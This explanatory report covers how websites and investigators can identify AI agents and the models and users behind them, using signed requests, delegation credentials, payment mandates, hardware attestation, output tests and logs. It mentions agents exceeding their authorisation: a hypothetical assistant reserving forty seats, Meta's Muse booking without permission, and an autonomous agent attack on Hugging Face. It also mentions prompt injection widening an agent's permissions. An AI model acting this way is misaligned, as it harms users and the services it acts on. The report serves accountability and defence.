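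The draft has no way to revoke a stolen key everywhere at once. The company can only remove the key from its directory, and sites will keep accepting it until they refresh their saved copies. The draft's example directory lets sites keep their copy for up to 24 hours. Suppose the airline fetches such a directory at 9:00 on Monday, and the company discovers the theft and removes the key at 10:00. The thief can still pass as the travel assistant at the airline until 9:00 on Tuesday, unless the airline refreshes its copy early or blocks the address.

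Meunier and Major describe short signature lifetimes as the only remedy that works faster. Short lifetimes limit the use of a copied signature, but they don't stop someone who has the private key from signing new requests with new dates.

### Unsigned requests

A site learns nothing from a missing signature, because people's browsers don't normally sign requests, agents don't have to, and even the companies that have begun signing sign only some of theirs. Google signs some requests from its Google-Agent, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Testing Web Bot Auth To Verify AI Agent Requests*. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta began signing around 12 October 2026, but that few requests from its Muse agent carried a signature at the end of that month.

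An unsigned request that claims to come from Google's agent could be genuine. Google tells sites to keep relying mainly on user-agent strings, IP addresses and the domain names registered for those addresses. A missing signature would be evidence of a fake request only if the deployer had announced that it signed every request, and even then a proxy might have removed the signature headers.

### Agent cards and registries

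An address in a header doesn't tell the airline whom to call. Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026), in *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, propose that deployers publish a small file, called a Signature Agent Card, to go with their keys. The card can give:

- the agent's name, a page describing it and a contact address
- the user-agent string and IP addresses that it normally uses
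- whether it acts on a user's request or crawls by itself
- what it does with the data it collects
- how many requests a site should expect, and how to slow it down

In the case of the forty seats, the contact address would matter most, because the airline could use it to write to the travel company within minutes, without going through the cloud provider or a court.

The deployer fills in its own card, and almost every field is optional. The card covers much less than the agent cards in *Visibility into AI Agents*. It has no field for the underlying model, test results or past incidents, and it describes the agent in general, so all instances would share it.

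In this proposal, a registry is a list of addresses where sites can find cards. Anyone could keep one, for example as a public file on GitHub, and each site could choose which lists to use. Guerreiro and colleagues warn that malicious actors may register details that don't belong to them, and they tell sites to reject cards with invalid signatures. A valid signature still wouldn't prove that the stated purpose is true. The June 2026 version was unfinished, with no agreed format for request rates and little on privacy beyond advice to limit and protect registries' access logs.

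### From HTTP signatures to a draft standard

The signing method was first developed for web software in general. *Signing HTTP Messages* (Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2020) described a way to sign selected parts of a web message so that the signature stays valid if other software changes the rest on the way. It became RFC 9421, the IETF's specification for HTTP message signatures. The RFC specifies how to build the text to be signed and how to sign it, but not how a site with no previous contact should find the sender's key.

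Cloudflare filled that gap with two proposals, which Meunier (2025) presented to the IETF's HTTP group in May 2025. One draft introduced the key directory and the `Signature-Agent` header, and the other explained how crawlers could use them to authenticate themselves. Meunier and Major later merged the drafts into the current specification.

The IETF set up a preliminary group in June 2025 and approved its charter on 23 October. According to the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page, the group planned to send two specifications by April 2026 to the steering group that approves IETF standards. One would cover authentication and the other a way to provide more information about a bot, roughly as agent cards do. A guide to good operating practice was due in August.

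The group appears to have missed all three dates. It adopted the authentication draft only in September, four months after it was due to finish work on it, and on 3 September its page still listed no document for any milestone. The draft might also change considerably. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports that a new coalition with unnamed members is also taking agent identity to the IETF.

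The charter limits the planned standard to websites meant mainly for people, and excludes APIs and connections between agents. A deployer could still sign API requests using RFC 9421, but the group isn't writing rules for that. The charter also excludes authenticating the user behind an agent and detecting bots that don't take part.

### Signed traffic is easier to follow

Like a long-lived instance identifier, a signature makes it possible to link an agent's visits. Sites that compare their records can pick out every request from `travelbot.example`, even if the agent changes IP addresses. Meunier and Major accept this loss of anonymity and say that an agent that isn't meant to identify itself should not use the protocol.

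How much the signature reveals about a user depends on how many people share the key. If ten thousand travellers use the assistant, the signature reveals little about any one of them. But if someone runs an agent at home and signs with a key on a personal domain, that person may be the key's only user. Every site the agent visits would receive the same identifier, and the sites could combine their records into a history of what that person reads and buys.

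The draft therefore advises against keys tied to a particular person and in favour of keys that represent a company, a role or an automated service. An earlier version gave this advice in the IETF's formal wording for requirements and recommendations, but Meunier and Major have since removed that wording. They also suggest rotating keys and avoiding long-lived key identifiers. However, rotation offers little privacy here, because the address stays the same and the protocol exists so that sites can recognise it.

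Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, take the opposite approach. Their system would let a site separate wanted from unwanted automated traffic and limit the number of requests without tying a request to a specific sender. The working group gave each of the two proposals forty minutes at its July 2026 meeting. The anonymous system could keep an overloaded site running, but it would be much less useful to an airline that wants to know whom to call about forty seats, since the request itself wouldn't identify a deployer.

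Sites have also asked for more detail than a deployer's signature provides. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes how servers can identify the intermediary but not the user behind it. If one customer of a shared agent behaves badly, a site that can recognise only the agent has to tolerate that customer or block everyone who uses the agent. Rijo reports that sites can now act against a single account on a shared agent by using a "Hashed User ID", a code that stands for the user. If an agent sends the same code to every site, those sites can track the user across the web. Sending a different code to each site would prevent that and still let each site block the account.

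## How can an agent prove whom it acts for?

A signature from `travelbot.example` shows the airline that the travel company sent a request, but the company may have a million customers. The agent needs a second credential, called a delegation credential, to connect a reservation to one of them and show that this customer wanted it. A delegation credential is a signed statement that a named person or organisation has authorised an agent to do certain things.

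Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* retells Cloudflare's illustration of the problem, in which a personal assistant named Ezra runs errands for four clients. When one of them disputes a purchase, the shop can't prove which client ordered it, because it dealt only with Ezra.

### Logging in as the user

The easiest way to let an agent act for someone is to give it that person's password. Biometric Update's *Indicio* describes a hypothetical traveller, Sarah, who gives her household's assistant the login for her frequent flyer account so that it can watch fares. One night the agent redeems 120,000 miles. Her husband may have asked it about a flight, or someone may have hijacked the account. The airline knows only that someone used Sarah's login, because a password doesn't show that an agent is involved or what Sarah allowed it to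 do.

Hiding the password from an agent protects the password but doesn't prove whom the agent acts for, because the website still receives an ordinary login. For example, a product that 1Password built for Anthropic's Claude fills in the login page itself after the user approves, so Claude never sees the password, according to Biometric Update's *Delegated identity stack emerges for AI agents to authenticate, act and pay*.

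South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues (2025) call this impersonation in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a common login standard. They want delegation to replace it, so that a service can tell the agent from the user and check what the user allowed.

Ordinary software already delegates access through a protocol called OAuth 2.0. For example, a calendar app might need a traveller's itinerary from an airline. The traveller logs in at the airline and approves the request, so the app never learns the password. The airline's authorisation server then gives the app a token that lets it read itineraries and nothing else.

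*AI Identity* identifies two assumptions in OAuth that agents break: that the user is present to consent, and that permission passes only once, from one client to one service. An agent may work for hours after its user has left, and it may give part of the job to another agent. Developers who use OAuth unchanged end up letting the agent replay the user's own token or giving it a broad API key.

### A user token, an agent token and a delegation token

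South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, extend OAuth and OpenID Connect, the login standard by which a provider such as Google confirms a user's identity to other websites. For the traveller, their scheme would work like this:

1. The traveller logs in at an OpenID provider, which signs a user token stating who the traveller is. Everyday logins already use such tokens.
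2. The traveller registers the assistant with the provider. An agent token identifies the assistant and can describe its abilities and limitations. A vendor could do this automatically when a user creates an agent.
3. The traveller signs a delegation token, which contains hashes of the user token and the agent token, what the agent may do (its scope) and an expiry time.
4. The assistant presents the tokens to the airline, which checks the signatures, the hashes, the expiry time and whether the request falls within the scope.

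The paper doesn't fix a format, but a delegation token for one flight might contain the following, plus the traveller's signature:

```
{
  "user_token_hash": "9f2c...",
  "agent_token_hash": "51be...",
  "scope": {
    "site": "airline.example",
    "action": "reserve",
    "destination": "New York",
    "max_price_usd": 600,
    "max_reservations": 1
  },
  "expires": "2026-10-01T18:00:00Z",
  "revocation_url": "https://provider.example/revoked"
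}
```

The hashes prevent anyone from attaching the traveller's permission to a different agent's token. A thief could still copy all three tokens, so the airline should also make the assistant sign its request with a private key that matches the agent token.

With this token, the airline could have accepted one reservation and refused the other thirty-nine. But the airline would have had to read and enforce the limit, and South and colleagues warn that such restrictions can depend on the other party. Without the `max_reservations` line, the token would have been valid for all forty.

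South and colleagues suggest that users describe the limits in plain language instead of writing these rules by hand. A language model would translate the description into rules, and the user would review the result. In their example, a user allows access to the directories for "projectAlpha" but not to financial folders, and the model turns this into a list of permitted and forbidden folders. They prefer rules about resources, such as folders and websites, because ordinary software can enforce them even when someone has tricked the agent. The translation is a weak point because a user may overlook a mistake in it, and an attacker could use prompt injection to make the model write broader permissions than the user intended.

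The strength of the proof also depends on who signs it. *AI Identity* describes an "on-behalf-of" method in which the agent sends its own credential and the user's token to an authorisation server, which issues a new token. The new token's `sub` field names the user and its `act` field names the agent, so a service can tell the two apart. But the server signs this token, so proof that the user agreed depends on the server's records. A token that the user signs is better evidence, but the user then needs a signing key and has to keep it safe.

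With both methods, the identity provider may see every service the agent visits. South and colleagues describe an alternative called verifiable credentials, which are signed statements that a user or agent holds and shows directly to a service. The holder can reveal only the part a service needs, such as the fact that the user is over 18. OpenID Connect's advantage is that many websites already support it.

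### When an agent gives work to another agent

Suppose the travel assistant has permission to spend $1,500 on flights and hotels, and asks a hotel agent at another company to find a room. The hotel agent needs permission to book one room for perhaps $400, but doesn't need access to the rest of the budget. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of the login standard, would require a check of the whole chain of delegations, and no agent could pass on more permission than it had.

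*Identity Management for Agentic AI* describes two ways to narrow permissions. One is token exchange, in which the assistant asks an authorisation server for a token with fewer permissions for the hotel agent. The server can apply one policy to every handover and stop issuing tokens if the traveller changes their mind, but contacting it takes time.

With tokens called macaroons and biscuits, the assistant can narrow the permission without contacting anyone. A macaroon uses a keyed hash H(k, m), a short value that nobody can compute from the message m without the key k. The issuer keeps k secret and attaches the value t₀ = H(k, m₀) to the original permission m₀. To add a restriction m₁, such as "one hotel room, at most $400", the assistant computes:

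t₁ = H(t₀, m₁)

It gives the hotel agent m₀, m₁ and t₁, but not t₀. The hotel agent can add further restrictions with t₁ as the key. It can't remove m₁, because that would require t₀, which it can't compute from t₁. The issuer, who knows k, recomputes the chain and compares the final value with the one presented.

This limits what the hotel agent can do but doesn't identify the agent. Unless each agent adds its name along with the restriction, a macaroon shows that the traveller's permission was narrowed, but not who narrowed it or who received it. It is also poor evidence for outsiders, because only someone with the secret key can check it. Biscuits use public-key signatures instead, so anyone with the issuer's public key can check them.

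Cancelling a permission is harder after an agent has passed it on. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* calls revocation largely unsolved, because there is no clear way to immediately cancel every copy further down the chain. Standards for sending revocation notices between companies exist, but each company has to adopt them. The paper also suggests limiting how many operations a credential allows. An agent whose credential covers only one reservation, for example, can do less damage before a cancellation arrives.

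Agents may also describe permissions to each other in ordinary language. South and colleagues propose that the receiving agent reply with its interpretation in a structured format, such as read-only access to two columns of a company's 2025 transactions. The user or the sending agent would then approve and log this reply, so an investigator could see how each agent interpreted its permissions.

### A purchase with signed mandates

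Payment schemes have the most detailed rules for delegation. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* specifies a scheme that Google created and later donated to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards. The scheme relies on mandates, which are signed statements of what an agent may buy and pay for.

Suppose the traveller asks the assistant to buy a round trip to New York for at most $600, then goes to bed.

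1. The assistant drafts an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate. "Open" means that they set limits without naming a particular order. They also contain the assistant's public key and, preferably, an early expiry time.
2. A trusted surface, meaning a screen controlled by ordinary software and not by a language model, shows the limits to the traveller, who approves and signs.
3. The assistant finds a flight for $540, and the airline sends it a signed checkout with the flight and the price.
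4. The assistant signs a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate with its own key. Both are tied to a hash of the airline's checkout, so neither is valid for a different order.
5. The credential provider, such as the traveller's bank, checks the payment mandates and returns a payment credential.
6. The assistant sends the checkout mandates and the payment credential to the airline. The airline checks the mandates, and its payment processor checks that the credential is meant for this order.
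7. The airline issues a checkout receipt, and the processor issues a signed payment receipt.

The airline makes three checks at step 6. It verifies that the traveller's mandate names the key the assistant signed with. It compares the hash with its own checkout. Then it tests the order against each limit: the flight goes to New York, and $540 is less than $600. If any check fails, the airline has to reject the order with a receipt that gives the error. If the traveller had stayed awake, they could have signed the closed mandates directly, without the open ones.

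If the traveller disputes the charge a month later, an investigator can repeat these checks and match each receipt to its mandate. Together, the documents show that the traveller approved a trip for up to $600, that the airline offered this flight for $540, and that the assistant accepted the offer. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which AP2 is designed to work with, treats mandates as stored evidence of consent. It therefore requires every mandate to be put into one standard text format before signing, since a difference in spacing could otherwise make an old signature fail verification.

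The evidence has gaps. The airline or the assistant may hold the checkout mandate, while the bank and the processor may hold the payment mandate. AP2 does not specify how long they must keep these records or how one party gets them from another. It also lets a shop accept mandates from a deployer on a list of trusted companies instead of checking the user's own signature. The travel company, as the deployer, then vouches for the traveller's consent, which is little help if the dispute is about its own software.

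A malfunctioning assistant could also use the same open mandate at several shops. AP2 forbids this unless the previous attempt was rejected, but it relies on the malfunctioning assistant to follow the rule. Each shop would see only one valid order, so the bank, which receives all the payment mandates, would be better placed to notice.

AP2 wouldn't have traced the forty reservations either. The assistant paid for none of them, and a shop needs a checkout mandate only to complete a purchase.

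Simpler limits are possible. Fortune (2026) reports that Cloudflare's wallets for agents come with optional spending limits and lists of approved shops. A spending limit can stop a payment, but by itself it doesn't give the shop a signed record of what the user wanted.

### Wallets that identify a person

A valid mandate doesn't necessarily identify the traveller to the airline. Trevor Butterworth, a vice president at the identity company Indicio, argues that AP2 and Mastercard's similar scheme, Verifiable Intent, address authorisation but don't independently establish a person's real-world identity. His company sells a product to fill this gap, but he is right that authorisation and identity are different. A bank normally knows its customer's name, while a shop may see only a key and a payment credential.

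With an identity wallet, the user keeps credentials from organisations that have checked their identity, and the agent presents them when a service asks. 

Help Net Security's *Proof’s x401 establishes an open protocol for AI agent identity and authorization* describes x401 largely in the words of Proof, the company that launched it. Under x401, a service states what it needs, such as a verified name, an age or authority to sign for a company. The agent presents a credential and an authorisation, and the service checks the issuer, the claim, the scope and the action. Any organisation that follows the protocol can issue credentials, so a credential's reliability depends on its issuer's identity checks, and each service decides which issuers to accept.

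Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity publicly proposed Trusted Agent Delegation on 5 November 2026. It combines several levels of user identification with reputation and ways to hold users accountable, so a site wouldn't have to demand every visitor's legal name. Biometric Update reports that the two companies were still forming a working group of agent builders, payment providers and companies that verify customers' identities.

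Some credentials don't include the person's name. Tools for Humanity scans people's irises to issue a World ID, and its AgentKit software lets an agent show that a human is behind its payment wallet, according to PYMNTS's *World and Coinbase Turn AI Agents Into Trusted Shoppers*. This could help a site limit each person to one free trial, but it wouldn't tell police who the person is.

### Agent identities inside organisations

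A company can give its own agents identities much as it gives accounts to its staff. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* names Microsoft Entra Agent ID and a product from Okta as examples. Such products help a company find the agents on its systems, approve them and audit what they do. The paper warns that vendors are building systems that work poorly with each other.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has released a preview of a feature that distinguishes between agents with the same permissions. Previously, several agents could share one role in a customer's account, so a record of the role didn't show which agent had acted. Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents* reports that AWS now gives each workload its own identity, using information from the AWS service that runs it. Customers can write access rules for a single workload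 and find its actions in AWS's audit records.

A workload can also show this identity to outside services in a format called SPIFFE. An outside service can check the signature, but it can't inspect the machines behind it and has to trust AWS and its customer. The identity names a running program but doesn't identify the employee who gave it a task. AWS addresses that separately with a credential broker, in preview, that lets agents use outside applications on behalf of users, within those users' existing permissions.

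| Approach | What it can link | Who vouches for the link |
|---|---|---|
| Payment mandates, such as AP2 | A purchase to a user's approval and a means of payment | The user who signs, or a deployer the shop trusts, and the credential provider |
| Identity wallets, such as x401 | An agent to a verified person or organisation | The issuer that checked the person's or organisation's identity |
| Identities inside organisations, such as the AWS preview | An action to one workload | The cloud provider and the company that runs the workload |

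An identity wallet would give the airline the most direct way to reach a traveller, while a workload identity would help the travel company find the faulty program.

### Problems that standards bodies haven't solved

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* concludes that existing standards work well when a user is present and one organisation controls the agent and its tools, but less well when an agent serves several people. Suppose a team adds an agent to a group chat, and only the manager may see salaries. If a junior colleague asks the agent about the budget, it isn't clear whose permissions should apply. The paper found no widely used protocol for shared agents.

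Asking users to approve every action doesn't scale either. In one of the paper's examples, a marketing analyst tells an agent to move an advertising budget to wherever it gets the most clicks, which could mean hundreds of separate operations within seconds. People who face that many requests start approving them without reading them. The paper suggests that users approve a general policy, such as a budget limit, and that software ask them only about unusual actions. Agents that click through websites are another problem, because they bypass the interfaces where services normally check permissions.

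The US standards agency NIST raised many of the same problems in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It asked companies and researchers how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, how to limit its permissions when nobody can predict what it will need, and how to tie its actions to a human's authorisation so that nobody can later deny the link. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. In a later post, NIST said that many of the difficulties have existed in identity systems for decades.

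The planned project is about agents inside organisations. Booth and colleagues exclude outside agents with untrusted sources from its first phase, so that phase does not address the airline's problem. The project was still soliciting comments in November 2026, according to *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, its page on the site of NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE.

### Permission is not the same as intent

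A valid delegation shows that a user authorised a scope, but not that the agent did what the user wanted within it. The traveller may have asked for a morning flight, but if the mandate includes only New York and $600, a midnight flight passes every check.

AP2 cannot fully deliver on its principle of "Verifiable Intent, Not Inferred Action". The assistant works out what the traveller wants and drafts the mandate, and the specification leaves open how it does so. If the assistant misunderstands, the traveller has to catch the mistake on the approval screen. An attacker who hijacks the assistant after the traveller signs can also choose any purchase that fits the limits, and the airline will still receive a genuine mandate.

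Mistakes of this kind already happen. Meta employees testing the company's Muse agent complained in internal chats that it had booked a non-refundable Airbnb without permission, according to press reports cited by Biometric Update. Meta called the problems isolated incidents. A credential showing that a user had given such an agent general permission to book accommodation would have been valid for that booking too.

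South and colleagues discuss apparent authority, a legal doctrine that can bind a person to acts that others reasonably believed they had authorised, even if the person didn't want them. A shop that checks a delegation credential has better grounds for that belief than one that sees only a login. The credential could therefore protect the shop while making it harder for the user to reverse a bad purchase. South and colleagues say it is uncertain how courts will apply such doctrines to AI agents.

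## Can outsiders check which model is behind an agent?

A signed request can show the airline which company runs the travel assistant, and a delegation credential can show which traveller it works for, but neither shows which model the assistant was using when it reserved forty seats.

The link to the model is the hardest to establish because the model never contacts the airline directly. The assistant's software sends text to a model, gets text back and turns it into a web request. That request can look identical whichever model wrote the text. The travel company can switch models overnight, send easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one, or buy access from a reseller that does this without saying so.

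### A chain of resellers

Cursor, a start-up that sells an AI coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2 in March 2026 without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5, a model by Moonshot AI. Cursor confirmed this only after users spotted references to Kimi, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. Moonshot then said that Cursor used Kimi through Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for others, in a post quoted by Willison (2026). Cursor said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the computing that went into Composer 2, so even the name "Kimi K2.5" would not fully identify the model.

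The chain can be longer. Microsoft's *FW Kimi K2.5* offers the same model to customers of its Foundry platform, while Fireworks runs it. Suppose the travel company builds its assistant this way:

| Company | What it knows about the model |
|---|---|
| Airline | Nothing, since it sees only the reservation requests |
| Travel company | Which model it ordered from Microsoft |
| Microsoft | Which model it sold, and to which customer |
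| Fireworks | Which weights its machines loaded |
| Moonshot | What it released, but not necessarily who is using it |

Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model, which means that Moonshot published its weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its outputs, so anyone can run it. Only Fireworks knows directly which model ran. Microsoft and the travel company know which model they ordered, and the model's developer may have no record of the session.

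### The deployer's word

The travel company could name the model in an agent card or a request header, much as the system identifier in *IDs for AI Systems* would. Even if the request were signed, outsiders would have to trust the company's claim. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) makes the same objection to signed receipts from companies that host models, because the receipts come from the party whose honesty is in question. An honest travel company could also be wrong, because it can only repeat what its supplier says.

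Asking the agent which model it runs on works no better. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, put questions such as "Who are you?" to four open-weight models, 500 times each. The models could give their family name and developer, but they answered questions about their size or numerical precision correctly less than 5% of the time. The researchers then instructed three of the models to say that they were Meta's LLaMA, and in most answers they did.

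A signed declaration is still useful because most deployers have no reason to lie about their model, and any that do lie leave signed evidence of it.

### Attestation by hardware

An attestation is a signed statement from hardware or a platform about what software is running on it. For models, it relies on a trusted execution environment, which isolates a running program so that even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read or alter it. Nvidia has built this feature into its recent AI chips. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes how it could work for a model whose weights are secret:

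1. The host starts an inference server, the program that runs the model, inside the protected environment. The server's source code is public.
2. The protected environment records a hash of the server program.
3. The server computes a hash of the weights it loads.
4. The hardware signs a statement that includes both hashes, using a key that the chip maker vouches for.
5. An outsider checks the signature and compares the first hash with the public source code.

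The outsider can trust the hash of the weights because the public code shows how the server computes it. The outsider needs to compare it with a reference hash from the model's developer to identify the model. A hash doesn't reveal the weights, so the developer of a closed model could publish one too.

A statement can connect the model to a particular answer only if it also covers the answer. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) proposes statements that a given model produced a given output from given inputs. To limit overhead, the server hashes the weights once, at startup, and one hardware attestation can cover a batch of queries.

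The protection slows the model slightly. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on one Nvidia H100 chip with and without it. With one request at a time, output fell from 117 to 99 tokens (pieces of words) per second. With 64 requests at once, which is closer to how a commercial host works, it fell only from 971 to 943. *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same pattern on the newer H200, where the slowdown shrank as batches and inputs grew. The slowdown is therefore a smaller obstacle than getting hosts to offer attestation and getting somebody to publish the reference hashes.

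Attestation also moves trust to the chip maker. Song points out that outsiders must rely on the maker's root keys and firmware, and on the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from physical traces such as timing. Attestation works only on chips that support it, and Song says this excludes Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium.

An attestation from Fireworks could prove that Kimi K2.5 answered certain questions, but not that the travel assistant acted on those answers. The travel company could show the airline a genuine attestation from one server while its assistant used a different one. The airline would need either a signed output that contained the order for forty seats or an attestation that covered the agent's own software as well as the model.

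Resellers add a similar gap. Many companies reach models through a gateway, which chooses the host, the model and the fallback, and records those choices itself. Wang and Tian (2026), in *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference*, put the gateway's routing code into a protected environment that signs a record of each attempt. The software added less than half a millisecond in 95% of their single-request tests. The signed record proves that the gateway requested a certain model from a certain host, but not what the host then ran.

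Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need to trust hardware, since they let a host prove mathematically, without revealing the model's weights, that it ran a computation. They are still far too slow for this. The most efficient earlier system that Song knows of takes 71 to 93 times as long to produce a proof as the model takes to read its input. Song's own design checks only random samples of the computation, but a proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, still took 450 seconds on a graphics chip. With the default settings, a host could also replace just under half of the tokens in every response and still pass the check.

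### Comparing outputs with a reference model

Statistical tests need no cooperation from the host. The tester sends the same prompts to the suspect endpoint (the address where a host or reseller answers requests) and to a trusted copy of the advertised model, then compares the answers. Cai and colleagues write the claim under test as

P_actual(y | x) = P_spec(y | x)

where x is a prompt, y is an answer, P_actual is the probability that the suspect endpoint gives that answer, and P_spec is the probability for the advertised model.

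Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, tell models apart by their biases when asked to choose at random. When asked to pick a number, each model gives some numbers more often than others. Suppose the reference model answers 7 in 600 of 1,000 trials and 3 in the other 400, while the suspect model answers 7 in only 15 of 50. If both were the same model, the probability of a gap at least this large occurring by chance, called the p-value, would be about 3 in 100,000.

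The test uses five such prompts and combines their p-values, p₁ to p₅, into one:

T = (1/5) × Σ tan[π(½ − pⱼ)]

p = ½ − arctan(T)/π

A small p-value adds a very large number to the sum, so one revealing prompt can outweigh four uninformative ones. The method raises any p-value below 0.0001 to 0.0001. If one prompt gives 0.0001 and the other four give 0.5, T is about 637 and the combined p-value is 0.0005, below the usual threshold of 0.05.

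Miao and colleagues tried this on 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, with each posing as each of the others. For the four models whose costs they examined, a test of 250 requests was right more than 99.5% of the time and cost between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents. Building a reference took another 5,000 requests and cost at most 96 cents, and the tester can reuse it.

Such tests work less well against a host that tries to evade them. The host can recognise test prompts and send only those to the real model, or substitute a cheaper model for just some requests. In an experiment by Cai and colleagues, a test on longer texts did no better than chance when 20% of the answers came from a quantized copy, which stores the model's weights less precisely to save memory. That failure matters more to a customer who paid for full precision than to an investigator who only needs to know whether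 the model is Llama.

Tests can also flag honest changes. *API-TAIL* (2026) lists several changes that hosts make without documenting them, including changes to default instructions and to temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports a test that flagged a different model 78% of the time and a slight change in temperature only 8% of the time. But it flagged the same model 61% of the time when only its reasoning effort had changed, and a deployer may adjust that setting for ordinary reasons.

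The largest test of real resellers among these studies suggests that wrong model names are common in at least part of the market. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined shadow APIs, unofficial resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 at lower prices or in countries that the developers don't serve. The study found 17 shadow APIs in use across 187 research papers and tested three, with eight models each. A tool called LLMmap sent a set of queries to each of the 24 endpoints and compared the responses with a library of known models to find the closest match.

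Eleven endpoints matched something other than the advertised model, and three more matched it poorly. At two resellers, the model sold as "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. Zhang and colleagues also tested the tool on six endpoints of their own, where they knew which model was running. It wrongly flagged honest endpoints 3% of the time and missed substitutes 5% of the time. At that rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce about one false alarm, so false alarms are unlikely to explain all eleven mismatches.

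Still, some of the eleven would make little sense as fraud. One reseller's GPT-5-mini matched the more expensive GPT-5, so the tool may confuse closely related models more often than the six test endpoints suggest. A correct match also doesn't prove that a reseller is serving the model honestly. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched at all three resellers, but it answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly there, compared with 84% through Google's own API.

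The airline can't run any of these tests on the travel assistant. The tests require putting chosen questions to the model hundreds of times under known settings, but the airline only receives the requests the assistant sends. Forty reservation forms contain almost no free text to analyse, and what they do contain depends on the traveller's wishes and the travel company's instructions. The airline might recognise the agent's software framework from its behaviour, but the same framework can run many models.

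An investigator who has already found the travel company could question its assistant, but that would help identify only the model in use today, not the one running on the afternoon of 1 October.

### Evidence that some model takes part

A website can more easily test whether a visitor uses a language model at all. Xu and Li (2026), in *Proof-of-Agentness*, want to help websites that welcome agents keep out simple scripts, which can submit junk at almost no cost. They note that a valid Web Bot Auth signature doesn't show that a visitor uses a language model, because a script can sign requests too.

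Their challenge is roughly a CAPTCHA in reverse. The site fills a story template with random names and figures and asks a question about them. Because the site generated these details, it can compute the answer directly, while the visitor has to work it out from about 800 words of text. Eight language models answered 96.5% of the questions correctly, using an average of 1,647 tokens per question. Two scripts that searched for keywords and simple patterns answered 21% and 4% correctly.

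Those were weak opponents, and someone who learned the templates could write a better script. A visitor could also use a model to pass the challenge and a script for everything after that. Repeating the challenge more often would make this workaround more expensive but would also slow down honest agents.

Xu and Li also tried to recognise agents without a challenge from signals such as timing, scrolling and mouse movements. They recorded 720 visits to a test shop by twelve people, several scripts and several agents. Four classifiers identified the type of visitor correctly 95.8% of the time on average. Every error was a script classified as an agent or the reverse, and the method is meant to tell these two apart. The data also covered only three shopping tasks on one site.

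Neither method identifies the model. Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and five other models all scored at least 85% on the challenge, so a pass could have come from any of them. The airline can conclude only that some agent is probably involved, which is also all it would learn from the least specific agent identifier.

### The developer's records

For now, the best evidence of which model an agent used is usually the log of the company that ran the model. If that company also developed the model, it knows exactly which version answered which account. The developer could make this link in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent system, but the company had not determined which model drove it, or whether that model was hosted or open-weight, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous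 AI Agent Attack*. Five days later, OpenAI named its own GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, according to Secure Blink's *Hugging Face did not know at the time of its own disclosure*.

OpenAI was both the developer and the deployer in that case, so it had both sets of records. If someone else had deployed the agent, the developer would first need to know which account to look up. Outsiders also have to trust the developer's answer, since they can't inspect the log or the weights.

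When another company hosts the model, that company has the record instead, so an investigator of the Kimi-based travel assistant would have to contact Fireworks, not Moonshot. Someone who downloads Kimi K2.5 and runs it on their own machines leaves no such record with any company, and can delete any log the machines keep.

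## What should an activity log record, and who keeps it?

A signed request leads the airline to the travel company, but tracing it further depends on what somebody recorded at the time. Suppose that on 15 November 2026 the travel assistant cancels the seat of a passenger who has never used the assistant. (The incident and its figures are invented.) The airline has a cancellation request with a valid signature from `travelbot.example`. The travel company has to find out which session sent the request, for whom and why.

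### One record, field by field

To answer those questions, the company's log needs a record of each action, with roughly these fields:

| Field | In this case | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10:15:32 UTC | When the agent acted, and in what order |
| Request ID | `r-58c2` | Which entry in the airline's log is about the same action |
| Instance | Session 9127 | Which running copy acted |
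| Parent instance | Session 9120 | Which agent gave it the task |
| Account | Customer 3316 | Who the user was |
| Model version | Kimi K2.5, through Fireworks | Which model drove the agent, and which other agents may have the same fault |
| Tool called | `cancel_booking` | How the agent acted |
| Inputs | An instruction to cancel booking K7Q2 | What the agent had read before it acted |
| Outputs | A cancellation request for K7Q2 | What the agent tried to do |
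| Target | `airline.example/cancellations` | Which service it acted on |
| Result | "Cancelled" | Whether it succeeded |

On its own, this record looks bad for customer 3316, because the instruction to cancel K7Q2 is explicit. But the instruction came from session 9120, whose records show that the customer had asked it to cancel his own Friday flight. The session searched his email for the booking reference, took the wrong one from a message that a colleague had forwarded, and started session 9127 to do the cancelling. Without the parent field, the travel company might suspend a customer who did nothing wrong.

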